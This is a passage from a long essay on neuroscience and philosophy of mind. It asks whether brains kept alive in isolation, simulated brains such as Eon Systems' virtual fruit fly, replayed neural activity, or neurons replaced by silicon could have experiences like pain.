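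Pascual's result is some evidence against Thompson and Cosmelli's claim that only organisms have the flexibility needed to support a brain. A computer-controlled pump kept the blood flow adequate for a few hours. But the experiment isolated the brain's circulation and left its nerves connected, and the pigs were anaesthetised, so it didn't show how well the pump would support an awake brain, whose demands change constantly.

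Vrselja and Sestan founded a company, Bexorg, that uses a machine derived from BrainEx to keep donated human brains metabolically active after death, so that drug developers can test compounds on them. These tests require living cells but not coordinated brain activity.

### What an awake, isolated brain would need

These experiments suggest conditions under which an isolated brain might have experiences, but nobody has met all of them. The brain would have to come from a body that was still alive or had died only minutes earlier, and the upper brainstem would have to stay attached. It would need a pulsing supply of oxygenated blood, a substitute for a liver, and fluid without drugs that silence neurons. The cat experiments suggest that such a brain could be awake with very little sensory input, at least for some days. To feel the pain of a burned hand, it would also need the right signals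 at the cut nerves or in the thalamus.

The builders would also want to know whether the brain was conscious. Most tests for unresponsive patients require working senses, because a doctor has to speak to or touch the patient. The perturbational complexity index works without them. A magnetic coil held against the head excites neurons in one part of the cortex, and EEG records how the response spreads. A computer turns the response into a grid of ones and zeros showing where and when activity rose, then measures how far the grid can be compressed. In dreamless sleep the response tends to stay local or spread as one uniform wave, so the grid compresses easily and the score is low. In someone awake, different areas respond at different moments and in different ways, so the score is higher.

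Researchers calibrated the index on people who could say whether they had been conscious, including people who described dreams or ketamine experiences afterwards. The usual cutoff for consciousness is about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and Cambareri, 2026) used magnetic pulses and EEG on one critically ill patient who seemed to be in a vegetative state, and found possible signs of consciousness that other advanced tests had missed.

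Colombo's and Bauer's teams both recommend using the index to test isolated hemispheres. However, stimulating epileptic tissue could set off a seizure, and a boundary established in ordinary brains may be wrong for a damaged hemisphere, and even more so for laboratory-grown tissue. The method would better suit a healthy adult brain on a pump because, apart from its blood supply and severed nerves, it would be the same organ that researchers used to calibrate the index.

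A high score would suggest that the brain was conscious, but would not show what it was experiencing, such as pain in a hand. Bayne and colleagues mention decoding brain activity as a possible way to find this out. Researchers have trained computers to work out roughly what people were dreaming about from their brain activity, but a program trained on ordinary brains might misread an unusual one. The builders of a vat could reduce this problem by training the program on the same person before the operation, while that person could still say what they felt.

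The builders could also ask the brain what it is experiencing, because a brain in a closed loop, unlike an island of awareness, has both input and output. About 15% of patients in a vegetative state can change their brain activity when asked, for example by imagining a movement. The builders could send a spoken question along the auditory nerves and read the reply from the commands the brain sent to its missing mouth or hand. If the brain replied that its hand hurt, they would have the same kind of evidence that a patient gives a doctor, provided they could rule out that their own decoding had produced the words.

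## A simulated fly brain in a simulated body

A computer model of a brain would need the same signals as a living brain, but no blood, pump or surgery. For it to feel anything, substrate independence would also have to hold. The nearest working example is a simulated fruit fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. A simulated brain steers the fly and receives signals from its simulated senses.

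### The brain and the body

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how five people joined parts that mostly existed already. The brain came from a model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues published in 2024. They took the fly connectome that Dorkenwald's team had reconstructed and gave each of its roughly 140,000 neurons the same simple behaviour. Signals from other neurons push a neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage drifts back to its resting level when no signals arrive. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. When neuron *j* fires, it pushes the voltage of neuron *i* by an amount proportional to

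w × s_j × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses (contact points) from *j* to *i*, and s_j is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The number w is the same for the whole brain. If one neuron has 30 exciting synapses on a cell, another has 10 inhibiting ones, and both fire together, the net push on the cell is 20w.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain that Shiu's team adjusted only w to fit the model to real flies. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then got 91% of 164 predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. Shiu is a co-author of that report, but his team tested the predictions on real flies by recording from neurons, silencing them and switching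 them on with light.

The body is NeuroMechFly, which researchers in Lausanne built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 joints and runs in software that calculates forces and contacts.

### Round the loop

The simulation alternates between the brain and the body. An event in the virtual world activates the sensory neurons that would respond to it in a real fly. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Eon's software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands, such as a walking speed. The body carries out the commands for the next 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly touches and tastes. The software then passes these changes back to the brain model.

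| Event in the virtual world | Sensory neurons activated | Output neurons | What the body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leg or the mouthparts touch sugar | Sugar taste neurons | MN9 | Feeds |
| Dust settles on the antennae | Touch neurons in the antennae | Antennal grooming neurons | Grooms |
| The fly picks up the taste of food | Taste neurons | Two types for steering, one for speed | Turns and walks |
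| A dark shape rushes closer | Neurons that detect approaching objects | Escape neurons | Nothing yet |

This is a closed loop, because when the fly turns left, it then tastes what is on its left. The senses update about 67 times a second, which Eon's engineers think may be too slow for some behaviours.

The loop between the simulated brain and body also uses only a few of the roughly 1,300 neurons that descend from a fly's brain to its nerve cord. Eon's engineers decided how strongly a given amount of dust should excite the antennae, and how sharply the fly should turn when a steering neuron fires at a given rate. They describe such settings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand".

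The brain model sets only a walking speed and direction. Controllers that came with the virtual body then move the six legs. Other researchers had trained these controllers to imitate real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord controls the legs. Eon's engineers compare their approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

That is a reasonable way to predict where the fly will go, but a real nerve cord also sends signals back to the brain. Eon's description of the virtual fly's senses includes taste, smell, vision and touch on the antennae, but not leg position, so the brain sends the command to walk but seems to get almost none of the sensations of walking.

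Vision barely affects the fly's behaviour either. The visual signals come from a separate model of the fly's visual system, published by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues in 2024. Eon copies that model's activity into the matching neurons of the main brain model, but its engineers call the result "decorative" for now. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the glowing neural activity beside the fly in the video comes from this visual model, so the video's most striking evidence of a working brain shows the part that affects the fly's behaviour least.

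### Sugar without hunger

When the virtual fly touches sugar, it eats. A real fly's response depends on hunger, but Eon's engineers say that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing from the brain model. The model's connections never change and it has no record of past meals, so eating should not affect how the fly responds to food later. The model also has no equivalent of the AgRP neurons that drive hunger in mice.

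Shiu's published model also produces no activity without input, whereas a living brain generates most of its own activity. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues noted that nobody had yet simulated a fly brain with all its neurons active at even their normal resting levels.

The virtual fly is no closer to feeling fear than to feeling hunger. When Shiu's team activated the neurons that detect approaching objects, the model's escape neurons became active, as they would in a fly about to flee. But Eon has not built escape into the body, so the virtual fly would keep walking if a predator's shadow fell on it. If the engineers added a controller that made the fly jump, it would look frightened, although its brain would be unchanged.

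Even someone who accepts substrate independence, and so thinks a simulation could feel something, has little reason to think that this simulated fly is hungry or afraid, because it lacks most of the organisation that makes hunger and fear more than reflexes.

### Was it an upload?

A few days after the video appeared, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Many neuroscientists objected. Uploading usually means copying a particular brain into a computer by emulating it, and researchers distinguish emulation from simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, say that a simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's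 diary might write just like that person, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out.

Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argued that the virtual body hid the brain model's faults. A body that can already balance and walk on its own can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation wants researchers to check whether the model's neurons, including those that act as an internal compass, fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and whether a supposed upload has the memories of an individual fly.

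Shiu partly agreed with the critics. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes him saying that the simulated fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and their colleagues at the University of Washington posted a study in which they made the critics' point in a different way. They built what they called a digital sphinx by connecting a virtual fly body to a simulation of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with about 300 neurons.

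The researchers randomly assigned signals about the position of the fly's body and legs to the worm's sensory neurons. A separate artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The researchers trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewarded it for moving the legs as real flies do, but they did not change the worm's wiring. After training, the sphinx walked very much like a fly.

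The worm's nervous system can't contain instructions for walking on six legs, so the translator must have learned them. It only needed sufficiently varied activity from the worm's nervous system, and the researchers argue that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well.

This is why lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. Suppose a faithful model would produce realistic walking 95% of the time, and an unfaithful one 90% of the time because a trained component makes up for its faults. Seeing the fly walk realistically then multiplies the odds that the model is faithful by 95/90, or about 1.06. If the odds were 1 to 99 before, they are now about 1 to 94. If unfaithful models produced realistic walking only 1% of the time, seeing it would make the odds almost even.

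The worm study doesn't show that Eon's brain model is wrong. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon says that the training went into the walking controllers and that its engineers chose the links between brain and body by hand. They chose neurons whose roles biologists already knew. A random network would be unlikely to connect sugar to feeding and dust to grooming, so the fly's wiring contributes something. But Shiu had shown this in 2024 without a body, and the video adds little, since a short program that made the body eat when it touched sugar, groom when dusty and otherwise walk would have produced much the same footage.

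Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests replacing the connectome with a randomly connected one, as a control, to see whether the behaviour persists. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Other fly models have passed similar tests. When Lappalainen's team disrupted the wiring of their visual model, or changed which synapses excite and which inhibit, it became much worse at detecting motion.

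The next fly simulations may not need borrowed walking controllers. In 2026 Janelia, with help from Google, released a connectome of a male fly that covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, with more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon used it to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't show a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of slashing at blocks in time to music, had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others and hardly used its vision. In other cases a flexible program on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior, as in the sphinx.

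### From worm to human

Zanichelli and colleagues compared progress in five species as of September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Example of a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About 150 | 136 detailed neurons steer a worm's body towards a chemical |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80,000 | A fish, later built as a robot, holds its place in moving water |
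| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, and the nerve cord in a male | Most of the brain, but not cell by cell | Shiu's model |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | A patch of visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% of the brain | About 100 | 86 billion simplified neurons, mainly to test the computers |

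The largest recordings are also slow. They measure activity about once a second in zebrafish and about twice a second in mice, and a neuron can fire many times between measurements. Light scatters before it reaches most of a mouse's brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry.

The worm is the best evidence that wiring isn't enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the animal since 2011, yet nobody has reproduced its full behaviour. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the wiring. One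 reason is that neurons also release chemicals, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that reach cells they have no synapse with. Biologists have identified 461 matches between the worm's neuropeptides and the receptors that detect them, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation of the worm included any of this signalling.

Most models also lack the direct electrical links between neurons, the brain's support cells, and the way synapses strengthen or weaken with use. Nobody knows which of these an emulation would need, but some of them probably matter a great deal to experience. An anaesthetic can make a person unconscious within a minute without cutting any connections, so whether a brain feels pain doesn't depend only on its connectome. A model that contained only the wiring would leave out whatever the drug acts on.

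Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the choice of detail as a trade-off between accuracy and the data and computing power required. The 2008 roadmap listed eleven levels of detail, from whole populations of neurons down to individual molecules, with each level requiring more of both. Linssen and Koene propose choosing the level using tests that compare an emulated person's skills and neural activity with those of the original. Tests of skill would catch some errors, such as missing synapses that had erased a memory. But an emulation could pass them and still feel less pain than the original, or none, if its makers had left out some process that affects feeling but not performance. Linssen and Koene point out that some processes, such as the control of local blood flow, may affect behaviour too subtly for anyone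 to notice without a special test.

### A body for an emulated person

An emulated person would need a simulated body as well as a simulated brain. Sandberg, a neuroscientist who was then at Oxford, told Gizmodo he thinks the stomach flutter people feel when nervous alerts parts of the mind that haven't registered that something is wrong. He argued that an emulation without the flutter could still be afraid, but its fear would feel different.

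This claim is milder than William James's and fits better with the evidence that people with spinal cord injuries still feel fear. The problem is more basic for Eon's fly, which has no racing heart and nothing in its brain that would register one.

Sandberg thinks the simulated body would need far less detail than the simulated brain. Most hormone levels change in fairly simple ways over seconds or minutes, so simulating them would take little computing power, and biologists can map which neurons have receptors for them. The hard part is working out what makes the body release them. He would include glucose and oxygen, because constant ideal levels of both might feel odd, and perhaps adenosine, which builds up during the day and makes people tired. He would leave out the spleen and most of the mechanics of the gut. But the spleen is part of the immune system, and the brain detects immune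 signals in the blood, so an emulation without any substitute for those signals might never feel ill.

Like Thompson and Cosmelli, he thinks that the brain has to act on its surroundings, but he accepts a virtual body in a virtual world. He said that projecting patterns onto the visual cortex would not be like seeing, because people see by moving their eyes. He also warned that good behaviour would not prove that the emulation had the right "feel". The digital sphinx later showed that good behaviour can prove little.

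### Emulated animals

Researchers will probably emulate animals before people. Virtual mice could then replace real ones in experiments, but Sandberg worries that the virtual mice might suffer. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as saying that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail". This argument is about the person doing the pinching, so it holds even if the simulated mouse feels nothing.

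Sandberg also argued in *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) that we can't know whether an emulated animal suffers or is just numbers in a computer, so it is better to be safe than sorry. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2016), he turned this into a principle of analogy, under which experimenters should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. They could also do things for it that they can't do for a real animal, such as blocking its pain receptors perfectly. The principle extends to the animal's surroundings. Sandberg told Gizmodo that a virtual mouse with a poor sense of smell would have a worse life, because mice depend so much on smell, and that nobody knows much about how things smell to them.

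Mineault reports that after the male fly connectome came out, one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. He is probably right about the current ones, because they are simplified models that share a fly's wiring and little else. Sandberg's principle applies to emulations, so it doesn't cover them.

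The concern will grow as the models improve. A virtual mouse would be useful for testing painkillers only if it responded to injury and to the drug for the same reasons a real mouse does. Experimenters would then have much more reason to think that a pinch hurt it.

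## Replaying a brain's activity without its usual causes

In an emulated mouse, as in a real one, neurons would make other neurons fire. Suppose instead that a machine forced every neuron in a living person's brain to fire exactly as it had during an earlier experience, whatever the other neurons were doing. Nobody has done this to a whole brain. If the person had burned a hand the first time, would they feel the pain again? If so, experience depends only on which neurons fire and when, and a device could produce it without the senses, the nerves or even the connections between neurons.

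### From two neurons to a whole brain

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, argues that replaying a brain's activity without its usual causes would bring back the experience. He wants to show that a computer model trained only to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour could have the animal's experiences, so he needs to show that it doesn't matter what causes the activity.

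Mitelut starts with a circuit of two neurons that receives signals from the senses and the rest of the brain. An experimenter records every incoming impulse, cuts the incoming connections, and then delivers the same impulses with the same timing through electrodes. If there is no randomness, the two neurons fire exactly as before. He concludes that nothing "from a first person perspective" could reveal whether the input was natural or artificial.

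This is input substitution on a tiny scale, and it is hard to fault. He then applies the same reasoning to a network of neurons that excite one another. The experimenter removes the connections between them too and gives each neuron the signals it would have received from the others. Every neuron still fires as before, so he concludes that artificial activation could produce any conscious state, even one involving the whole brain.

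He supports this with a causal graph. Let C be a conscious state, let S₁ and S₂ be the brain states that are together sufficient for it, and let P₁ and P₂ be the earlier states that normally cause S₁ and S₂. The arrows run from P to S and from S to C, which gives

C ⊥ (P₁, P₂) | (S₁, S₂)

In words, once S₁ and S₂ are fixed, P₁ and P₂ make no further difference to C. In the hot pan example, P might be the impulses arriving from the hand, S the activity they cause in the cortex, and C the pain. An electrode that produced the same S would produce the same pain.

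The argument is weakest where it moves from the small circuit to the network. The neurons inside still affect one another when the experimenter replaces only the signals from outside, but not when the experimenter replaces every connection. If S is just a list of which neurons fire and when, the replay reproduces it. But if S includes neurons making one another fire, the replay has destroyed part of S, and the graph no longer supports any conclusion about C. Mitelut assumes that the list is enough. This step depends on the necessary and sufficient conditions for conscious states, which he acknowledges his theory doesn't give.

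The difference is easy to see in the notation from the discussion of the vat, where x is the brain's state and u is its input. Normally

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Input substitution changes the source of the input u but leaves f, the brain's own physiology, unchanged. A full replay replaces the whole equation with x(t+1) = r(t+1), where r is the recording. If a stray impulse occurs in one neuron at the fifth step, it can affect other neurons and change everything that follows under input substitution, but it has no effect in a full replay because the sixth state comes from the recording.

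Appealing to first-person experience doesn't help either. If the replay left someone unconscious, they would not notice any change, since they would not be aware of anything.

### The scattered brain

Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) explores what else follows if firing patterns are enough to produce an experience. A rich young man's body is rotting, so his scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and use electrodes to induce the firing patterns of pleasant experiences, such as looking through a hole in a frozen pond. They all believe that neural activity determines what a person experiences.

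One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The scientists plan to run a tiny wire between each pair of neurons that the accident separated. One scientist, Cassander, worries that the halves may need to be next to each other. The others reply that nothing in the brain could detect the distance between them.

But impulses would take slightly longer to cross by wire, which would disrupt the pattern, and radio has the same problem. So the scientists fit each half with a cartridge that plays the impulses it would have received from the other half. The timing is now perfect, but neither half has any effect on the other. Cassander objects again and gets much the same reply.

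After that, it is hard to find a reason to object to any further step. The two halves can sit in laboratories on opposite sides of town and run on different days. People keep dividing the pieces until, ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. An attendant called Spoilar realises that two neurons of the same type are interchangeable, so one could do the work of both. By the same reasoning, one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience, and any ordinary head already contains such neurons. But then nobody's experiences are evidence that they have a brain of the usual kind, so the physiology that inspired the project leads to a conclusion that undermines it.

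A reader who finds this absurd has to reject one of the steps, and the natural one to reject is the switch from wires to cartridges, after which an impulse in one half no longer causes an impulse in the other. Someone who accepts the cartridges but insists that the halves run at the same time has to explain why timing matters between things that don't affect each other. Accepting every step means accepting that the connections never mattered. The scientists cut the causal links only to avoid a delay, and they could have slowed all the brain's other impulses to match it instead.

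Some readers may have to stop agreeing with the story even earlier. Zuboff doesn't make clear whether the original electrodes only start a pattern that the neurons then continue, or drive every neuron throughout. If they drive every neuron, the connections between neurons had already stopped mattering before the watchman arrived.

### Seeing green again

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, turn the story into an experiment that extends existing laboratory methods. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every impulse in every neuron of her brain. The largest electrode array they mention has 65,536 channels, far too few to record every neuron in a human brain. They ask whether the participant would see green in each of three situations.

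| Step | What the experimenters do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Play the recording back into every neuron | Neurons no longer determine one another's firing |
| 2 | Also block every synapse in the brain | Neurons can no longer signal to one another |
| 3 | Also cut out the visual cortex and move it away | Parts of the brain are no longer in the same place |

The playback uses a voltage clamp, a device that holds a neuron's voltage at whatever value the experimenter chooses, overriding the signals from other neurons. The neurons fire identically at every step. The participant also presses the button every time because the replay drives the neurons that control her finger, so the press is not evidence that she saw anything.

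If she doesn't see green at the first step, the same firing came with an experience once but not the second time, so experience depends on something besides firing. If she sees green at all three steps, we have no reason to object to further cuts, and we end up with a conscious brain made of scattered neurons.

Gidon and colleagues think that several leading theories have no principled way to avoid this. For example, one theory ties consciousness to feedback between areas of the cortex, and global workspace theory ties it to broadcasting information across the brain. A replay could reproduce the firing involved in either. Supporters of theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field can reject the third step, because moving tissue changes the field. Supporters of integrated information theory can reject the first step, because their theory requires the parts of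 a system to act on one another.

This overstates the problem for global workspace theory. Broadcasting means sending a signal to other areas, which then respond to it, and during the replay no area responds to another. Functionalists can also reject the argument's first step without adding anything to their view, because they define a mental state by its causes and effects, and the replay removes most of these. The argument is a serious problem only for theories that identify an experience with a pattern of activity, regardless of what produces it.

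Gidon and colleagues also compare the brain with the stomach and the heart. If a machine replayed a stomach's recorded contractions and secretions, the food would still be digested, and a replayed heart would still pump blood. The brain might be different because digestion and pumping are effects on something else, food or blood, so it doesn't matter what makes each cell act. In a conversation, the causes do matter. If two actors in separate rooms recited the two halves of a recorded conversation, the words would be the same, but neither would be answering the other. Nobody knows whether experience is more like pumping blood or more like a conversation in this respect.

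The answer would matter for research on pain. If neural firing is enough to produce experience, replaying the brain activity of an animal in agony would hurt it again. Otherwise, the animal might writhe without feeling anything.

### Machinery that does nothing

One way to explain what a replay lacks is to say that it no longer computes anything. A computation has to be more than a series of states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that, with sufficiently arbitrary labels, one could match the moving atoms in a rock to the steps of any program. The usual reply is that a system runs a program only if different input would have put it into different states, which is a counterfactual condition (one about what would have happened). A replay of the response to green doesn't meet this condition, because it would be the same if the light were red.

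In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) answers Zuboff by arguing that once cartridges drive the neurons, it is no longer true that neuron B would have stayed silent if neuron A hadn't fired, so the scattered brain isn't running the same program. But he also argues that running a program can't be what makes something conscious. He assumes that what someone feels during a period depends on the physical activity in that period, so an object that does nothing and touches nothing can't affect what they feel.

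He imagines a machine called Klara running a program that, according to the theory he is attacking, produces a conscious experience such as a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. He then designs a second machine, Olympia, whose troughs are in the order Klara visits them on one particular run. An arm moves along the row, filling or emptying each trough just as Klara did. The arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so even a supporter of the theory would deny that Olympia produces a toothache.

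Maudlin next puts a float in each trough and runs a chain from each float to a separate copy of Klara, which a wooden block holds still. If a trough contained something unexpected, its float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and that copy would take over. Olympia can now respond correctly to any contents, so it is running Klara's program, and the theory implies that it has the toothache. But on this run every trough contains what it should, so no float moves, the copies stay still, and the arm does exactly what it did before. Either the motionless machinery creates the toothache, or running the program isn't enough to produce it.

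He then imagines the chains rusting until, on some run, they would snap if anything pulled them. The theory implies that the toothache stops at that point, even though the machine's parts all move as they did before.

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a similar case in a simulated network of five neurons with two input cells. Green light activated both input cells and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. The researchers recorded the response to green and replayed it with a voltage clamp, which adds current only when a neuron departs from the recording. The clamp had to supply the missing input during red light, but it supplied no current during green light because the neurons already matched the recording. Yet with the clamp on, the network would have responded to any colour as if it were green. If its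 experience depended on the computation, switching on the clamp during green light would change the experience even though the clamp supplied no current.

Supporters of computational theories have replies. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports the philosopher Colin Klein's objection that Olympia is a special kind of machine that gets its answers in advance, so it isn't doing the kind of computation consciousness might depend on. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a more general rule that idle parts don't count if removing them would leave the present activity unchanged. Under this rule, Olympia isn't conscious with or without the copies of Klara, and the idle clamp presumably makes no difference either.

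This seems the best reply, because it makes experience depend on parts that actually affect one another. It is also consistent with much of what Maudlin says. He argues against defining the mind by a program while ignoring what causes what, and he allows that a silicon brain might be conscious.

| Arrangement | Do neurons make one another fire? | Would a different input change the firing? |
|---|---|---|
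| Living brain with artificial signals at its nerves | yes | yes |
| Brain with wires joining its halves | yes | yes |
| Network with the clamp on but idle | yes | no |
| Brain with a machine forcing every neuron | no | no |

If experience depends on neurons actually making one another fire, only the forced brain loses its experience. If it depends on what the neurons would have done with a different input, the network with the idle clamp loses its experience too. If firing patterns are enough, experience stays the same in all of these arrangements.

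### Replay in mice

Researchers can already replay small parts of a recorded experience in living mice. In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), Marshel, Kim and colleagues altered neurons in the visual cortex so that they glowed when active and fired in response to light. They showed the mice horizontal or vertical stripes that moved, noted which neurons responded to each, and then used holograms to aim light at those neurons alone.

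The researchers stimulated groups of about 30 neurons in four mice that had not been trained on any task. Other neurons that responded most to the same stripes tended to become active too. To make sure the light hadn't hit these neurons directly, the researchers based part of their analysis only on neurons well away from any target, which excluded almost half of those recorded. Activity in the remaining neurons still resembled the response to real stripes.

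Other mice learned to lick a spout when they saw lines in one orientation but not the other. Science News' *Manipulating nerve cells makes mice ‘see’ something that’s not there* reports that in total darkness, stimulating about 20 neurons was enough to make these mice respond as if they saw the lines. According to Carl Zimmer of the *New York Times*, stimulating as few as two neurons could trigger the response, and thousands of others then became active.

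Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained nine mice on a similar task. The mice's average score, the percentage of correct licks minus the percentage of mistaken ones, rose from 31 to 97. Each mouse had a group of about 14 neurons that fired together when it saw the rewarded stripes, and also when it licked at the wrong stripes. The researchers used a statistical model to find the neurons most likely to activate the whole group. Stimulating two of them made a mouse lick with no stripes on the screen, provided that the rest of the group became active. Stimulating them while faint stripes were on the screen improved the mouse's performance. Stimulating unrelated neurons while clear stripes were on the screen made performance worse.

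Later work has tested how closely the artificial activity resembles the natural kind. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) trained a decoder on the visual cortex's responses to real stripes. The decoder could also classify the activity produced by stimulating neurons with light when there were no stripes. However, *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) reports that stimulating neurons with the same preference can have opposite effects on the rest of the network, depending on the number stimulated.

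The mice may not have seen stripes. The neuroscientist Anne Churchland told Zimmer that a mouse can't say, "Oh, wow, I saw a horizontal bar". Mice can also learn to respond to stimulation that doesn't copy a natural response. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020), they learned to detect the activation of arbitrary groups of neurons in the touch cortex. They needed about 14 active neurons to notice the stimulation, and their detection stopped improving at about 37. Learning may explain some of the licking in the visual experiments, but it doesn't explain why the artificial activity resembled the response to real stripes even in untrained mice.

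Mitelut cites both 2019 experiments as evidence that artificial activation can produce perceptions. They support that claim, but not his step from replacing input to replacing every connection, because they depended on the connections between neurons. The light reached a few neurons, which then activated others in the usual way. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a few extra impulses in a single neuron affected a large part of the surrounding network. If the 2019 researchers had blocked the synapses, stimulating two neurons would presumably have had no effect on behaviour. Both experiments are best understood as input substitution, with the artificial signal entering inside the cortex.

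### How far in the signals can go

Gidon and colleagues use an example to distinguish replacing the brain's input from replacing the causes inside it. A person wearing glasses that turn every scene green would have the same brain activity as someone receiving the replay of green. But the glasses change only the input to the cortex, where neurons still respond to one another. Someone who thinks the replay abolishes experience therefore has no reason to think the glasses do.

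A device that sent the signals of a burn through the cut nerves of a brain in a vat would be like the glasses. If forcing every neuron to fire as it did during a burn would bring back the pain, then signals that led to the same firing would too. If forcing the neurons would fail because they have to act on one another, the device would still work, because it would let them do so. Input substitution therefore doesn't depend on whether a full replay would succeed.

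Whether the brain would have the same experiences may depend on how far into it the signals go. Gidon and colleagues point out that if cause and effect between neurons matters for experience, there should be a limit to how much of the brain an implant for blind people can control. Beyond that limit, adding electrodes would make them see less. Current implants stimulate too few neurons to test this. The builders of a vat would avoid the problem by putting the signals into the nerves. If they had to replace a damaged area of cortex, the substitute would need to respond to the rest of the brain rather than just play a recording. Clark's imagined replacement for the motion area presumably would respond in this way.

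Supporters of the enactive view can ask why the links between neurons would matter but those between the brain and the body wouldn't. Someone who rejects the full replay can answer that a device in a closed loop, unlike a recording, supplies links of its own. They can't answer that causes are irrelevant.

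## Replacing neurons with other materials

A full replay leaves the neurons in place but stops them from affecting one another. The opposite change would replace the neurons with something else, such as silicon chips, but preserve all their effects on one another. If a person still felt pain on touching a hot pan after this replacement, substrate independence would hold, at least for silicon, and it would be more plausible that a computer model of a brain could feel something too. No surgeon has come close to performing this operation, so the arguments about it are hypothetical.

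### One neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that two systems with the same functional organisation have exactly the same kinds of experience. ("Qualia" are the qualities that make up phenomenal character.) A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the current states of all the parts and on the input, but not what the parts are made of. The description must be detailed enough to determine what the system would do in any situation, and Chalmers thinks that for a brain, listing the neurons is probably enough.

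Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in a patient's brain with a chip. The chip detects the electrical and chemical signals that used to reach the neuron, then computes and sends the signals the neuron would have sent. The surgeons then replace the neuron next to it, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. The surgeons continue until the patient has no neurons left. The patient keeps their body and behaves throughout as they would have without the surgery.

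Chalmers starts by assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove:

1. Suppose that the patient feels nothing at the end, because silicon can't support experience.
2. The stages of the operation then run from an ordinary person to a system that feels nothing. Neighbouring stages differ by one neuron, and the organisation is the same at all of them.
3. Experience must therefore either vanish at one stage or fade over many.
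4. If it vanishes, replacing a single neuron wipes out everything the patient was feeling.
5. If it fades, there is a stage at which the patient has faint experiences but believes that they are vivid, although nothing is wrong with the patient's reasoning.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the patient probably still feels what they always did.

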